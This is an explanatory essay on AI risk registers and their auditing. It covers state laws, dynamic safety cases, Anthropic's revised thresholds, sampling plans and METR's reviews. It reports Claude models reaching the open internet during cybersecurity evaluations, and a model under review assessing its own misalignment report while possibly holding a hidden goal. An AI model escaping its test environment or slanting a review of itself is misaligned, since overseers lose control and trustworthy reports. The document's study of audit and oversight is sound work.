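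New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final version largely follows California's law. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which predates the final text, the Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York". Under that wording, a model would not have to be on sale to be covered. California's law has a similar effect because its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model's development, storage and use.

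The timing matters a great deal for internal models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. That whole period could fall between two of California's quarterly summaries. The EU rules apply to models that are or will be on the European market, so they may not cover a model such as Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. Anthropic could publish an analysis sooner under its own 30-day rule than under either of these, if it quickly decides that the rule applies.

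A developer can put all these deadlines in its register, but it should not use them to decide when to update an entry. A quarterly summary can report that an internal model gained access to the company's code in October, but the owner of that model's row needs to know before the model gets access.

### Safety cases linked to live data

Some researchers want to automate part of this work. Developers in other industries usually write a safety case, an argument that a product is safe, before the product enters service, and they revise it by hand. A *dynamic safety case* links that argument to continuously updated measurements, so staff can see when a change has undermined part of it.

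For D2, the main claim might be that the deployment leads to no more than 0.15 serious incidents a year. Four limits, invented here for illustration, could support that claim.

| Supporting claim | Source of the measurement | How often it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 250 harmful attempts a year | Misuse monitoring | Daily |
| No more than 1% would succeed without the filter | Tests and expert judgement | With each new version of the model |
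| The filter misses no more than 5% | Red-teaming | Monthly |
| The filter screens at least 99% of requests | Count of requests served and screened | Hourly |

If all four measurements were at their limits and harmful attempts were no more common among unscreened requests than among screened ones, D2 would have about 0.149 incidents a year. If coverage fell to 97%, software could mark the fourth claim as false and warn the owner that the main claim no longer had enough support. The planned update has a success rate of 2%, which would make the second claim false before release.

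Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed a system for creating such arguments and partly automating their revision. They borrowed the idea of *safety performance indicators* from self-driving cars, where engineers use them to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold on the road. They demonstrated the system on a template safety case about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not on a developer's actual deployments. No AI developer appears to have published a dynamic safety case that it uses for its own deployments.

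The most uncertain quantities are not the easiest to measure continuously. A computer can count requests every hour, but D2's success rate depends on expert judgement that may be months old, and a screen full of green indicators could make that old guess look current. The system also cannot detect a flaw in the argument. It would have had no indicator for contractors if nobody had thought of them as a source of risk.

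Developers could start with just an alert that reopens D2's row when coverage falls below 99%. This would provide much of the benefit and needs only two counts and an email. The invented developer would learn more from a reliable count on D4 than from a sophisticated safety case for D2 alone.

### When the definitions change

A risk rating can change when the developer redefines what it is rating, even if the deployments stay the same. In 2026 Anthropic reworded two of its main thresholds, the points at which it considers stronger safeguards necessary.

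| Threshold | February 2026, version 3.0 | July 2026, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Could enable damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Could replace scarce specialists in making a weapon with effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |
| Automated research | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress has doubled for reasons likely related to automation |

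Anthropic changed its weapons threshold in May, saying it wanted to follow the threat of concern more closely. The new version requires less harm, so a model that could help cause another disaster on the scale of COVID-19 might cross it without having crossed the old one. But the new version also requires the model to help in a specific way, by doing work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that made a new weapon possible in some other way might have crossed only the old threshold. thezvi thinks the specialist route is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at nothing else.

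The research threshold changed twice. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. In its example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so a year at double the rate would bring two ninefold increases, or 81-fold growth. Anthropic said on its website that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's log.

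In July, Anthropic dealt with a harder case. Suppose that progress on some capability index would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI assistance, but AI tools keep it at the earlier rate of 15. AI has tripled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but this does not cross the threshold under version 3.4 because the actual pace has not doubled. Anthropic argues that such a trend could well continue steadily instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to detect acceleration. The choice is defensible, but a reader who took "AI doubles the rate of progress" to include this example would conclude that the threshold had been crossed.

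The August Risk Report used the revised wording. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic found that the pace had not yet doubled. Anyone comparing this with February's finding has to allow for the newer models and the new definition.

Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of its policy and a log of changes, so the revisions are fairly easy to trace. thezvi nevertheless expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants much stronger reasons for loosening them, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

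A developer could treat a new definition like any other change and have someone outside the launch team approve it. The old definition would still apply to any model already under assessment. On the day of the switch, staff would rate the same deployments under both definitions. If a broader definition of "serious misuse" raised D2's figure from 0.1 to 0.3, readers could then see that the increase came from the new definition rather than from a change in D2's risk.

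The register needs to treat changes in uncertainty separately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic calculated its August misalignment rating, which rose from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic divided the main part of the risk into three kinds of misalignment: known kinds, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it considered how likely the misalignment was, how much harm it would cause and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models cannot easily undermine oversight without leaving evidence.

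These steps pointed to very low risk. Anthropic then chose "low" instead, "due to increased uncertainty", as quoted by thezvi. Its best guess apparently stayed in the same band, but it was less confident in that guess.

A change in a risk estimate can matter a great deal even if the most likely value stays the same. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a risk will cause 0.01 incidents a year and a 10% chance that it will cause 0.1. If an unexpected incident makes the developer raise the probability of the higher rate to 30%, the expected rate almost doubles, from 0.019 to 0.037 incidents a year. A register that recorded only the most likely rate would still show 0.01.

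Each new rating should come with a reason: the deployment changed, the evidence changed, the definition changed, or staff found an earlier mistake. Anthropic found such a mistake in its February rating for weapons. The August misalignment rating has more than one reason. The incidents reduced Anthropic's confidence, but the report also assessed Mythos 5 and Model 2 instead of Opus 4.6 and presented its argument in a new form. Rating Opus 4.6 again by the August method would show how much of the increase came from the newer models.

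## Auditing the register

Staff can follow every rule for updating a register and still record something untrue. An engineer may restore D4's filter for only one group of contractors but report that it is back on, and the owner may have no reason to doubt the report. In an audit, someone who did not write the entries checks them against other evidence.

### How chemical plants audit themselves

The American process-safety rule that requires management of change also requires an audit at least every three years. The employer has to certify that its procedures are adequate and that people follow them, since a plant could fully comply with a poor procedure. At least one auditor must know the process. The employer must document its response to every finding and, later, that it has corrected the problem. It must also keep the two most recent audit reports, so an inspector can see whether the same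 problem appears in both.

Guidance attached to the rule recommends that an impartial person trained in auditing lead the audit. The auditors read documents, interview staff at all levels and inspect the equipment, because any one of these sources can mislead. Suppose operators must test an alarm every month. The log may list twelve tests a year, but an operator may admit that the night shift signs it without doing the test, and the alarm may not sound when the auditor trips it.

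The guidance also suggests tracking each finding and reporting its status to managers until someone documents that the work is complete. An employer may decide not to act on a finding, but it has to explain why.

BP audited its refineries before the 2005 explosion at Texas City. After the explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board urged the company to set up an independent panel, which former Secretary of State James Baker led. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) examined BP's five American refineries and concluded that the company did not have an effective system of process-safety audits. It raised concerns about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of their work, BP's reliance on internal auditors and the limited review of their findings. The audits concentrated on whether legally required management systems existed, and BP did not appear to use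 the audits to check whether those systems made the refineries safer.

BP also sometimes failed to fix the problems its audits did find. The same problems reappeared in later audits, which suggested to the panel that BP had not identified and corrected their causes. Overdue equipment inspections and tests were a particular problem. The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor to report on progress every year for at least five years.

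An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose an auditor finds that D4's filter is off, the developer turns it back on, and the auditor closes the finding. But the flag for staff testing still works on outsiders' accounts, so the filter will be off again when the developer hires a second rating firm. The finding should stay open until engineers have changed the flag.

### An audit plan

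Accountants can start with an entry in the books and look for the transaction, which can reveal false entries, or start with a transaction and look for the entry, which can reveal omissions. An auditor of an AI risk register needs to do both, and also to check that work marked complete has been done.

| Check | Starting point | Evidence | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row to live system | An entry in the register | Live settings and a test from the auditor's own account | D2's entry lists version 7 of the filter; the auditor confirms the version and sends a test request |
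| Live system to row | An endpoint, key or stored conversation | The row that covers it | A contractor's conversation should lead to D4 |
| Closed action to proof | An action marked complete | A dated test by someone other than its owner | The auditor sets the staff flag on a contractor's account and confirms that the filter still blocks |

The auditor should choose the items and tell the owners as late as possible, because an owner who knows a week in advance that the auditor will examine D2 can tidy it up.

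The auditor also needs to trace the register's numbers to their sources. D2's miss rate of 0.05, for example, comes from a test in which the filter missed 50 of 1,000 attempts and the other 950 apparently failed. The auditor could read a random sample of 95 of those 950. If two had in fact produced a useful answer, then about 20 of the 950 probably did, which would raise the miss rate to about 0.07 and D2's risk from 0.1 to 0.14 incidents a year. An estimate based on two cases is rough, but it would justify grading the whole test again.

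The best way to verify a closed action is to test its result. After its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic decided that staff should keep API keys outside the test environment and verify the environment's configuration before every evaluation. An auditor could pick ten evaluations run since then and ask for the record of each check, which should be timestamped before the evaluation. The auditor could also try to reach an outside website from the next environment staff prepare.

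### How many entries to check

Suppose the invented developer's register has grown to 40 pairs of a deployment and a safeguard, and the records for 2 of them are wrong. The auditor checks 10 pairs at random and leaves 30. The chance that both wrong records are among those 30 is:

*30/40 × 29/39 = 0.558*

The auditor therefore has a 44% chance of finding at least one error. Checking 20 pairs raises this to 76%, and reaching 95% requires checking 31.

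Ten checks are much more likely to find an error when the register is badly kept. If 8 of the 40 records were wrong, the auditor would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. Finding no errors in ten checks is therefore decent evidence that the register does not have many, but poor evidence that it has none.

The auditor should choose some pairs by how much harm they prevent, because some errors matter far more than others. D2's filter prevents 1.9 expected incidents a year, so the auditor should check it every time. With time for 20 checks, the auditor could examine the 10 pairs that prevent the most harm and 10 of the other 30 at random. If both errors were among those 30, the chance of finding at least one would be 56%, compared with 76% if all 20 pairs were chosen at random. But the auditor would be certain to find any error in the 10 pairs that prevent the most harm.

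Errors are also likely to share causes, so an auditor who finds one wrong record should check every other pair that depends on the same flag, team or software.

An auditor who samples only from the register cannot find a deployment that nobody listed, even by checking all 40 pairs. The other sample therefore has to come from the live systems. If an unlisted deployment handled one request in a thousand, a random sample of 500 requests would have only a 39% chance of including one of its requests. Sampling endpoints would work better, because a quiet endpoint is as likely to be chosen as a busy one. Best of all, the auditor could set up an unlisted endpoint and see whether the developer notices it when matching endpoints to rows.

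### A question about 141,006 runs

Anthropic had trouble with an incomplete list in 2026. On 30 July, it disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents.

US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the incidents on 10 August and received a response on 24 August that he found insufficient. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) asked again which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, a question he thought Anthropic had not fully answered. He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

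A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the first review had relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Casar had understood from Anthropic's response that the earliest incident was in April and went unnoticed for about three months, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven. Anthropic might have taken longer to find it if an outside reviewer had not needed the transcripts.

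That discovery prompted Anthropic to search 481 million transcripts, many from outside cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small test of the search. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about one time in twenty. The staff who designed the search also already knew what those four looked like. The search does make it unlikely that there were dozens more incidents of the same kind.

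The September post partly answers Casar's question. The 141,006 runs were cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have accessed the internet. A full answer would also include the first and last dates and a list of models. Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply to the second letter, which set a deadline of 15 September. thezvi reprints a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. According to thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

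A register could already hold the answer if staff made a record for every large search. The record would give the dates, models and types of evaluation, explain how someone compiled the list, and note what it left out. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. If network monitoring had a safeguard record, its owner field would show who was responsible.

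### Internal auditors

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to the board, so the managers it examines cannot easily overrule it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which such a team could work.

| Level | What the auditors examine | Example for the invented developer | How quickly findings go out of date |
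|---|---|---|---|
| Model | What the model can do and how well filters and refusals work | Does the filter miss no more than 5% of attempts? | Fastest |
| System | Access, logging, monitoring and security around the model | Do all of D4's requests reach the filter? | Less quickly |
| Governance | Who decides, who approves and who hears about problems | Did someone other than the requester approve each bypass? | Slowest |

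An audit at only one level could have missed that the filter was off on Anthropic's contractor platforms. At the model level, auditors would have tested the filter and probably found it strong. At the governance level, they would have found a detailed policy and named owners. Only auditors who followed contractors' conversations through the live system would likely have noticed the failure. Gomez and colleagues give a similar warning from Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had not patched known weaknesses, and attackers exploited them.

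Governance audits are the cheapest of the three and interrupt engineers the least, so a company under pressure may be tempted to do little else. For an AI register, system audits probably offer the best value, because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills needed and the findings stay valid longer than the results of a jailbreak test.

Employees can see sensitive information without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company and bringing in outside specialists for particular audits. They also warn against letting people audit safeguards they recently helped to design. That could be hard to avoid in AI, because few people understand the filters well enough to audit them, and many of those people probably built them.

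Gomez and colleagues note that high-risk areas are normally audited once a year and that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, about ten releases would occur in the three years between a chemical plant's audits. They suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent audits for areas that change quickly, and, after an unexpected event, a rapid review lasting six to eight weeks. For the invented developer, software could check coverage every day, and auditors could sample the register every quarter. If two errors stayed in the register all year, auditors who checked a new random sample of 10 of the 40 pairs each quarter would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

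### Experts and procedural reviewers

Companies can also hire outside reviewers, who tend to do one of two jobs. A procedural reviewer checks whether the company did what it promised, such as whether staff ran a test on time and the right person approved the result. An expert reviewer judges whether the test supports the conclusion. In the invented register, a procedural reviewer could check every date and signature on D2's entry without knowing whether a 1% success rate was plausible. A biologist might see at once that the rate was too low but not check who approved it.

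METR has mainly acted as an expert reviewer of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and it later reviewed parts of the February and August Risk Reports.

| Section reviewed | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the review | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, automated research | Non-public materials supplied for this review, and some supplied for an earlier one | METR's updated review discusses redaction decisions and marks conclusions that rest on non-public evidence | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
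| August, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk low, with questions about the method, in what appears to be thezvi's summary of this review |
| August, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had | Risk low, but the early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

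METR most sharply criticized the February report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample and coarse questions, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it, a possibility that Anthropic overlooked in its argument.

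METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own evaluations. A register should therefore record whether a conclusion is right separately from whether the evidence given for it is adequate. If D2's figure of 0.1 was about right but the October test behind it was faulty, the owner could keep the figure but would still need a new test.

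Anthropic revised its text after seeing METR's comments, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. Without the original review, readers of the corrected report would not learn that the first version had a counting error. An auditor of a register should likewise keep the original finding after the owner has corrected the entry.

The review of automated research in August went much deeper. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In August, Anthropic had put the increase at less than double. The two estimates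 do not necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's covered the period to mid-July and METR's data ran to late October. But METR also thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' report, went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

Outsiders cannot fully check this disagreement. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The right to disclose such redactions is valuable because readers at least know that the published evidence is incomplete.

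A reviewer may also hold back criticism even when the developer redacts nothing. METR, which ran a pilot assessment of four developers early in 2026, admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to encourage comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a weak claim is reasonable, but a reviewer that needs companies to invite it back has a reason to judge unflattering claims weak. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose in future.

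### A review by the model under review

Mythos 5 reviewed the August draft on misalignment much faster, in 24 minutes according to The Next Web. Anthropic had asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew.

The review begins by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." The reviewer, Mythos 5, was also one of the two models the section assessed. If it had a hidden goal, it might have had a reason to approve a reassuring report.

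The review found the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but this had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted too much about one informative incident.

The second criticism is probably the most useful to an auditor. A model trained on a leaked test may do well on it without behaving well elsewhere, so the auditor needs to recheck every result that depends on such a test. The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

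Anthropic said that the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report without doing so. The process-safety rule would have required a documented response to each finding and, once the company had corrected the problem, proof of the correction. Anthropic could provide both in its next Risk Report.

Criticisms like these are useful because people can check them against the documents. The review's praise deserves much less weight, since a compromised or careless reviewer could write the same thing. A developer could test the reviewer by changing ten facts in a draft and counting how many of the changes it reports. The developer could also use another company's model, but would then have to give a competitor's system access to its most sensitive documents.

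The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could now demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports but had not done so by August.

### New duties and embedded evaluators

Most of these reviews took place because Anthropic agreed to them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit that looked only at the current state of the safeguards could miss a failure like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which lasted eleven months and so could start and end between two audits. The auditors would need to examine the whole year. For the contractor platforms, they would also have needed the raw transcripts, since there were no logs.

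In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, tech companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so a company that chose a friendly auditor, or none, would mainly risk embarrassment.

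Anthropic has gone further than a general pledge. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

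| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
| Third, METR only | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so the terms seem to have improved for the reviewers during the negotiations.

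An embedded team could audit a register far better than a reviewer who receives a finished report. It could pick a live endpoint and ask to see its row before anyone had time to write one. But customer data and details of model architecture remain off limits. Without customer data, METR might find it hard to check whether an exempt customer was using a model for the purpose that justified the exemption. Anthropic's own staff could run that check on accounts METR selected and give METR the results without names.

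*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Scripps News reports that METR takes donations rather than payment for its work, but accepts free access to companies' models. The criticism about independence is fair, but METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which suggests that it does not simply approve whatever it sees.

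The criticism about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. METR can publish a finding that a filter is off but cannot order Anthropic to turn it back on. A developer could partly make up for this by committing in the contract to have its board answer every finding in writing by a fixed date, and to publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early.
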